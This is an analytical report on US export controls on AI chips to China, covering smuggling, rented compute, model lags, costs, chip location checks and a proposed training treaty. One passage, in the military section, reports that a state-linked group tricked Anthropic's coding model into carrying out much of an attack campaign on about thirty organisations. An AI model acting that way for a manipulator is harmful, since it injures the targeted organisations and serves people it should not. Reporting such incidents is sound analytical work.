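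The public evidence does not establish that Nvidia knew of any diversion. Bessent has asked whether the company knew its client and did enough to prevent leaks. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia says it has formed a committee to oversee export compliance.

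### Why renting was allowed, and how much it supplies

BIS had advised that its rules did not cover rented computing power, because the chip stays where it is. Before November 2026, a non-Chinese data-centre company in a permitted country could therefore buy advanced Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese customers, as TechSpot explains.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy institute in Washington, argues that BIS could have restricted Chinese companies' rentals of computing power earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licences. It suggests that the government may have held back because rentals let American officials see what Chinese companies were doing, brought business to American cloud providers and gave the United States something to withhold later. BIS has less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not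 an export.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, takes these shares from a Nikkei Asia report. ServerNews gives the underlying amounts, in H100-equivalents:

| | Rented abroad | China's total | Share |
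|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

Rented chips would account for more than two-fifths of the growth. ServerNews reported the forecast in October, before the new US rule on remote access, so the 2027 figures are best read as what might have happened without the rule.

King can set only a loose upper limit on how much foreign computing power Chinese companies were renting at the end of 2025, about 9 million H100-equivalents. That is what remains of the roughly 20 million that had entered use worldwide after subtracting chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that do not rent them out, and chips reserved for leading American AI developers. Known deals add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that if the reports are accurate.

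In November, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. It put remote access at roughly a fifth of China's total computing power, down from more than a third in April. The share fell because ChinaTalk had changed its model of the total supply, while its estimate of the rented amount had risen slightly. The central estimates from King, ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress are fairly close, although they may rely on many of the same reported deals.

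#### Can developers train models on rented chips?

ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented chips made up a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, partly because they come in much larger clusters than domestic chips. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could use chips abroad for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. But during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second between Malaysia and Beijing hardly matters.

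Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that his analysis indicates DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the developers probably rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones, but his analysis does not show which.

The November rule seems to have reduced rentals already. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of excess computing capacity in Asia since the rule took effect. Data centres turning away Chinese customers would produce such an excess, but it does not show how many of those customers have found capacity elsewhere.

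### Enforcement during a trade truce

The US government has sometimes held back on enforcement to protect its relationship with China. Before it listed Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that officials were holding off on listing more than 100 companies they had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and CXMT. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

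Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. They left the chip dispute unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

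China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week if the two sides could not settle the dispute. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. Reviving the ban, or restricting rare earths again, would pressure American manufacturers but could end the truce. An economist quoted by NDTV thought China would do better to negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's administration.

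### What a chip supplier can and cannot stop

Concentrated manufacturing makes licensed sales easy to stop. Nvidia was the only seller of the H20, so one licensing decision in April 2025 ended shipments almost immediately. Resuming sales was harder because it also required China to accept the chips, which the United States could not compel.

A dominant supplier can also help detect smuggling. Investigators could compare Megaspeed's purchases with the chips at its sites because Nvidia had records of both. Nvidia could then cut the company off with a single decision. But it could not recover chips it had already delivered, and a smuggler could set up a new company and try to buy from one of many server makers and resellers.

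Chip suppliers have the least control over remote access. TSMC and Nvidia can establish who is buying a chip, but the owner can rent it to a different customer every month. The November rule is meant to extend the supplier's influence by making a data centre's future chip supplies depend on whom it serves. This should work best on operators that want to keep expanding and need Nvidia's next generation of chips, because an operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

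## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, and what have they cost?

Whether the controls have worked depends on what they were for. The aim could be to leave Chinese developers with less computing power, delay their best models, weaken China's armed forces or hold back its chip industry. Achieving one of these aims can hinder another. A ban on selling Nvidia's chips in China immediately reduces the supply of computing power, but it also gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. And a developer with too few chips can still release a good model if it can learn from a competitor's.

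### Who has the computing power?

China has between 5 and 14 per cent of the world's AI compute, depending on which chips count as Chinese:

| Chips counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Bought legally by Chinese companies, to the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Located in China, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| Usable by Chinese developers, including smuggled and rented chips | About 14% |

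Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of China's share of AI compute. That share has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any leading American cloud company. Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for Chinese developers in early 2026 is 14 per cent of that. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the middle figure. It uses customs and production data and finds that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States.

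Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary for the same reason. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that America has five times as much compute as China, Epoch's location figures imply seven times, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives 16. The gap between individual companies can be wider. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

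Comparisons of the largest known clusters are less reliable because Chinese owners publish little about theirs. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20 per cent of China's estimated computing performance.

The controls explain only part of this gap. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. On those figures, Chinese companies bought about a sixth as much compute as American companies (1 ÷ 4 ÷ 1.6). Without the extra cost, the same spending would have bought about a quarter as much, so most of the gap would have remained.

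This calculation probably understates the effect of the controls, because it treats Chinese spending as a free choice. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ChinaTalk, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have added about 40 per cent to the compute available to Chinese developers in early 2026.

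### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI compares models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current lag at six to seven months.

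Two widely cited estimates are lower. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. The institute was testing only cyber tasks, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents this as a general result.

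Epoch's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, and only indirectly compares countries. Chinese companies currently make most of the leading open-weight models, but some of their models are closed, and an American company could close the gap immediately by releasing the weights of its best model. Release dates also don't show how long a company had a model before releasing it.

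A lag in months can also hide large differences between tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises British and American tests of Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Beijing start-up Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But when the testers asked it to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

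Other measures make the gap look almost closed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). This percentage is hard to interpret because the last few points on a test may take a week or a year to gain.

These numbers compare China with the United States, so they don't measure the effect of the controls. That would require a comparison with a China that could have bought whatever chips it wanted. The controls could explain all of the seven-month gap, if Chinese developers would otherwise have drawn level, or none of it, if they would have been that far behind anyway. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it can't show how much of the gap they caused.

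### What would China have done without the controls?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and it is hard to infer. Stockpiles delayed the controls' effects. Chinese companies bought H800s legally until late 2023, and Huawei is still using Samsung memory it acquired before the December 2024 rule, so a model released in 2025 is weak evidence about the effect of the rules in force that year. Smuggling and renting chips also weakened the controls, so Chinese performance so far reflects the controls as officials enforced them rather than the stricter policy on paper.

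Better methods also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, came out four months earlier and used perhaps a hundred times as many operations as Kimi K2 Thinking. Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch's index and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the example shows that models trained with very different amounts of compute can score about the same.

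Some of that efficiency may be a response to the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that after 2022 Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them efficiently. If scarcity caused the shift, an estimate of how much the controls slowed Chinese AI should subtract what Chinese developers gained from it. But American companies can also read this research and apply its methods on far more chips.

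#### Learning from American models

Chinese developers also save compute by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies increasingly improve their models by having them attempt problems repeatedly, which uses a lot of compute. A competitor that collects the answers can skip much of that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

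ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work at all, whether through distillation, published research or stolen secrets. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. These estimates give a better idea of how much the shortage of compute might matter, but they do not separate the effect of the controls from other causes. Chinese companies also have less money, and the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

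Model rankings may miss most of the harm from a compute shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. Suppose a company has a tenth of its rival's chips. It can put most of them into one training run for two months and produce a model that looks competitive. But it has to postpone other experiments during that time, and it may be unable to serve many customers once the model is out.

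#### What the statistical studies measure

Jin and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after test. They counted how often developers "forked" (copied to modify) language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around major US policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones, or about fourteen and one extra copies a week per hundred projects. Subtracting the American rise, to remove anything that affected both groups equally, leaves an increase of 0.131 per project.

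The researchers rightly present this as an association. A popular Chinese model released in the same weeks could produce the same pattern, because it would interest Chinese developers more than other developers. The study measures interest in open software, so it cannot show whether the controls delayed Chinese models or made them worse.

ChinaTalk has modelled how long the November 2026 rule on rented computing will delay China in reaching a given amount of compute, counting chips in clusters of more than 2,000. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month. The delay would therefore reach ChinaTalk's headline figure of six months only if the rule stopped roughly half of the renting. The model forecasts only compute, and ChinaTalk expects a smaller delay in capability.

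### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have complained about access to chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

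The complaints have become more specific since the November rule. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that less computing power could make a future model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, originally due in November, was behind schedule. One source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot and Zhipu also face American efforts to stop distillation, so a late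 model alone would not show that the rule caused the delay.

These people have reasons to exaggerate. A chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a late product, and American companies that want tighter rules can quote the complaints. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says that a lack of compute holds them back and that stricter controls and less distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. But DeepSeek had little to gain by admitting a weakness in a technical report, and executives who mislead investors take a legal risk.

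The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese models, but only by months so far, and there is a good chance the delay is small. The case that the controls have reduced Chinese compute is much stronger.

### Lost sales and other costs

Nvidia has lost the most business. It shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 per cent from a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC, cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That gave Nvidia 34 per cent of the market, while Huawei had 28 per cent with 572,000. These shares are based on the number of chips shipped, so they are a poor measure of computing power.

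The fall of more than 500,000 chips overstates what American policy cost Nvidia, because China was also blocking imports of the H200 for much of this period. Nvidia, like ASML and the memory makers, can also sell elsewhere much of what it would have made for China, at least while supplies are short.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence for the common worry that lower sales leave chip companies with less money for research. Companies affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The paper takes this as a sign that the controls made them stronger, which goes too far, because a company that has lost a supplier or a customer may have to spend more on research just to keep its position.

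The controls have also disrupted business in other countries. In Southeast Asia, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* expect Malaysia to lose most, because it gained most from the data-centre boom. American companies have lost business too. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle backed out of a deal with Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. The deal would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years.

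### Did the controls create a competitor?

Chinese chip companies have done very well under the controls. SMIC was using only 68 per cent of its capacity in early 2023, and by mid-2026 it could not meet demand. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, more than doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026 to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million), according to Tom's Hardware. In July, the memory maker CXMT raised $8.6 billion in Shanghai's largest chip listing.

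But China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the October 2022 rule. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. Jin and colleagues note that the five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 both called for technological self-reliance. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States put it on the Entity List. SMIC was already shipping a simple 7-nanometre chip by the summer of 2022.

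The spending gives some support to both sides. The national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the controls began. Its third round, in May 2024, raised another 344 billion (about $47.5 billion), about as much as the first two together. The fund would surely have kept growing without the controls, though perhaps more slowly. Even the 2019 round may have been partly a reaction to American pressure, since the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. The fund is also only part of Chinese state support, much of which comes from local governments and state banks.

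The controls seem to have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the aims of their government. Officials had wanted domestic chips for years. Internet companies preferred Nvidia's and had little reason to put up with Huawei's software, but now they have to. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but according to Singh it plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027.

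The Institute for Progress replies that American sales would make little difference to this shift, because China can create demand for its own chips by restricting imports. China's refusal of the H200 is good evidence for that view. But China was able to refuse the H200 partly because its own chips had improved while the controls were in force.

Even if the controls have helped Huawei, China has lost more compute than it has gained. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make until 2028 or 2029. That would be more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. The balance could change in the 2030s if the controls lead Chinese companies to make good lithography machines and memory sooner. The importance of that possibility depends largely on whether the next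 few years of AI development matter more than later ones.

### Do limits on AI chips reach the military?

The official aims of the October 2022 rule were partly military, but it did not restrict most of the chips used in weapons. A missile or fighter aircraft takes many years to develop, and its engineers prefer parts with a long record of surviving heat and vibration. Many of those parts are made on process nodes far older than 16/14 nanometres, and Chinese foundries can produce them in large numbers. A drone can recognise a vehicle using a small model on a modest chip.

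Armed forces need much less compute than a commercial AI company with millions of users, although some of their work, such as simulating weapons or searching satellite images, does require large computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Three ordinary servers could therefore hold a copy, with some memory left for running it. If the Chinese government reserved just 1 per cent of the compute available to Chinese developers, its armed forces would have the equivalent of 28,000 H100s.

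The controls are therefore more likely to affect the military indirectly, by delaying the civilian models it adapts. A delay of a few months may not matter much to a military that takes years to adopt new software. It could matter more in hacking, where a better model is useful as soon as it is available.

There is little public evidence of actual military use. The Carnegie Endowment reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have tried to get restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. That shows demand from the Chinese state, although "state-linked" covers far more than the armed forces.

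Chinese state hackers have also used advanced AI without obtaining any chips. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group, which it linked to China, had tricked its coding model into attacking about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that a few of the break-ins succeeded. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, reportedly because of concerns about such abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

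## Could limits be enforced by the chips themselves or by treaty?

Once a company has sold a chip, it has little say over where the chip goes or who uses it. Built-in checks could extend its control by making chips report their location or stop working unless authorized. Governments could also agree to limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. Location checks are already in limited use, but chips that enforce rules by themselves are years away. A limit on training would probably last no more than a year or two unless governments also restricted research.

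### Locating a chip by its reply time

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance. The server times the exchange and applies a formula given in *Quantum position verification*:

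maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a signal arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. A chip-security engineer points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light. That would lower the limit to 1,000 kilometres, but a cautious regulator would use the larger figure in case a smuggler built a faster radio link.

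A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed the reply up. If a licence allows a chip in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, a landmark in Singapore should receive its reply within a few milliseconds. If someone moves the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply will take at least 25 milliseconds. Leaving a computer in Johor to forward the messages would not help, because they would still have to travel to Shanghai and back.

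The method works less well near borders. Every millisecond of delay in the network equipment adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a reply that reached a landmark there after 2 milliseconds would not show whether the chip was still in Vietnam.

GPS would be more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through data-centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Google's parent company reportedly uses something similar to protect its TPUs from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

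The most obvious weak point is the secret key. If a smuggler extracted it, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected area of Intel's processors that was meant to keep such secrets. Because of this risk, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by a "fingerprint" of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

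A location check is most useful for helping inspectors decide where to look, one of the uses proposed in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from IAPS, a Washington policy institute. It does not help with remote access, because a chip in Johor returns the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

### Licences and workload reports

An offline licence would limit how much computation a chip can do. The licensing authority issues a signed message that permits a certain amount. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. The owner can load the next message by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

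An allowance of 10²² operations, for example, would last an H100 about thirteen months at 30 per cent of its peak speed. If someone smuggled the chip to a barred buyer, the authority would refuse to renew the licence, and the chip would stop working once it had used up its allowance. A smaller allowance would stop it sooner, but honest owners would have to renew more often and would be hurt more by any mistake the authority made.

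Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which is technically similar. Another design spreads thousands of small locks across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At about 40,000 transistors each, ten thousand locks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Security is the harder problem, because the owner has the chip and can take as long as necessary to attack it.

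Workload reporting would show a regulator what the chips are being used for. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. In research that Ansari cites, software used such records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

Even if no one disguises their jobs, detection software that is 95 per cent accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are AI training. If the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind, it flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so more than four-fifths of the alarms are false.

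A developer could also save copies of a model during training, so that an inspector could rerun short stretches and check whether the results match. This would test the developer's account of a declared training run, but it wouldn't find a secret run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal for collecting evidence of how developers use their clusters, also excludes undeclared chips.

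### What is ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty of these mechanisms by how close they were to use:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records, on-site inspections | Deployable now |
| Recognising AI training from those records | Deployable now with cooperative users |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
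| Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, proof of training | Needs research |
| Built-in limits on links between chips, joint approval of training runs | Speculative |

Nearly all the mechanisms that would let a chip enforce a rule itself still need years of work, and the mechanisms that are ready mostly help a regulator monitor what people do. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

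Ansari based the ratings on published research and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed, so the ratings could be too pessimistic about work inside companies. A month later, Nvidia released software that included a simple location check.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Reuters reported that one supporter, Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

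The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is much milder. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a periodic audit at the buyer's site, so an exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip. The requirement also seems not to cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

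Rehman, who has no legal training, notices a weakness in the text. It does not require audits to be unannounced, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming has time to hide the evidence. The bill would also require chip companies to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the same pending defence package as the MATCH Act. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department could accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

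The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100s.

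Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that verifying a chip's location is infeasible. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the company had built software to estimate a chip's location from the delay when it communicates with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for monitoring the health of GPUs, and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialised companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence.

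Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2 per cent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. It runs on the server that contains the chips, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. If Nvidia compared the chips that report with the ones it sold, the missing chips would still be a useful clue. According to Nvidia's technical description, the software can also confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip's configuration, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Investigators would have less reliable evidence for the older H100s and H200s.

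Nvidia has not said what will happen to a company that refuses, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out. The obvious penalty would be to deny it more chips. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would gladly use the tool if it helped them get approved, but he worried about another hurdle for customers who had already passed background checks.

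### Few manufacturers, but wary customers

Because so few companies design and make AI chips, a rule about chip features would be easy to apply. If Nvidia added a feature to one design, millions of chips would have it within a year. Nvidia's GPUs already receive secret keys during manufacturing. Congress could bar TSMC from making chips for any designer that left out a required feature.

Customers can still object to chips that can be tracked or disabled remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied having built any and argued that a kill switch would invite hackers. An Indonesian bank might also reasonably hesitate to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off during a trade dispute. If enough buyers feel this way, the rule drives business to companies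 that sell chips without such features, and away from the supply chain that makes the rule enforceable.

Supporters of location checks have a good answer for now. Fleet Intelligence can read data but can't change how a chip works, and Nvidia is publishing the code that customers install so they can inspect it. A rule for all American designers would stop them from winning business from each other by leaving out location checks. Huawei would be outside the rule, but it can't meet demand even in China. This last point will be weaker if Huawei's output grows.

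The objections to remote off-switches are harder to answer. A stolen key or a software error could stop data centres in many countries at once, and Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical one. Several governments could share the decision to disable a chip, but nobody has worked out the details. A sensible policy would keep location checks separate from off-switches, since buyers who would accept location checks alone may refuse both if the two are combined.

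### A treaty to limit training

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could use the chip supply to restrain AI development worldwide. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt because it considers more advanced AI a threat to human survival. His scheme is based on an agreement that his colleagues Scher and others proposed in 2025.

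Governments would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations. Owners would have to move all their AI chips, except those in small clusters, into monitored data centres. Governments would track every new chip from the factory to these data centres and restrict research that makes the limit easier to get around. Each country would let the others check its compliance. People could keep using existing models.

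The scheme focuses on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model, but someone else can run it on a few. A large open model takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on one cheap drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove to another government that every copy is gone.

Inspectors would need to tell permitted work from prohibited training without seeing the secrets of companies or rival states. Ansari argues that the equipment can be breakable as long as tampering leaves a mark, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Barnett suggests that if governments don't trust even such equipment, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, though this would also stop people from using existing models.

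### New chips are easier to track than old ones

Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the few factories that make them, but would have to search for chips already sold.

Rapid growth in production reduces this problem. The world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make another 23 million in 2026. A register of new chips that began in January 2026 would therefore cover more than half of the world's AI compute within a year. Older chips also break down, and their owners could not replace them without appearing on the register.

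But even a small missing share can provide a lot of computing power. If 1 per cent of the 2025 stock stayed hidden, it would equal 200,000 H100s. In a single cluster running at 30 per cent of peak speed, those chips could repeat the estimated computation for GPT-4 in four days. The hidden share could easily be larger, because a government that expected a treaty would have reason to stockpile chips first.

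### How long would a limit last?

Suppose a treaty prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the estimated total for training GPT-4, and let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At 30 per cent of peak speed, those chips would need nearly seven years to reach the limit.

Distributed training could greatly shorten this. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would reach the limit in two and a half days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. If slow connections reduced their speed by nine-tenths, they would still take less than a month. So far, the models developers have trained over ordinary internet connections are much smaller than frontier models, so this is more a future risk than a current loophole.

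Barnett lists possible responses, including capping the memory in unmonitored clusters, allowing only smaller clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Allowing only smaller clusters would bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection. He also accepts that skilled evaders might be able to disguise their traffic.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they help everyone, including people with only a few chips. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. With the treaty limits above, the two ends of that range lead to very different results:

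| Yearly improvement | When 16 H100s could match the original limit with a one-year run | Limit needed after three years to keep out the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | After about 21 months | 4 × 10²² operations |
| 10 times | After about 10 months | 10²¹ operations |
| 60 times | After 5 to 6 months | 5 × 10¹⁸ operations |

A single H100 could carry out 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in about five hours, so no system for counting chips could enforce a limit that low.

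The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. Studies that measure how accurately a model predicts text tend to give estimates of progress near the lower end. They leave out most of the gains from what developers do after the first stage of training, such as having a model practise on problems. Comparisons based on test scores include those gains, so they give higher estimates. They may also include gains from better training data and from distillation.

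The result also depends on whether researchers look at the first model to reach some level of ability or at later models that match it. Matching it takes less compute, because the later developer knows what worked and can learn from the earlier model. Some improvements also save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a single yearly figure can be misleading.

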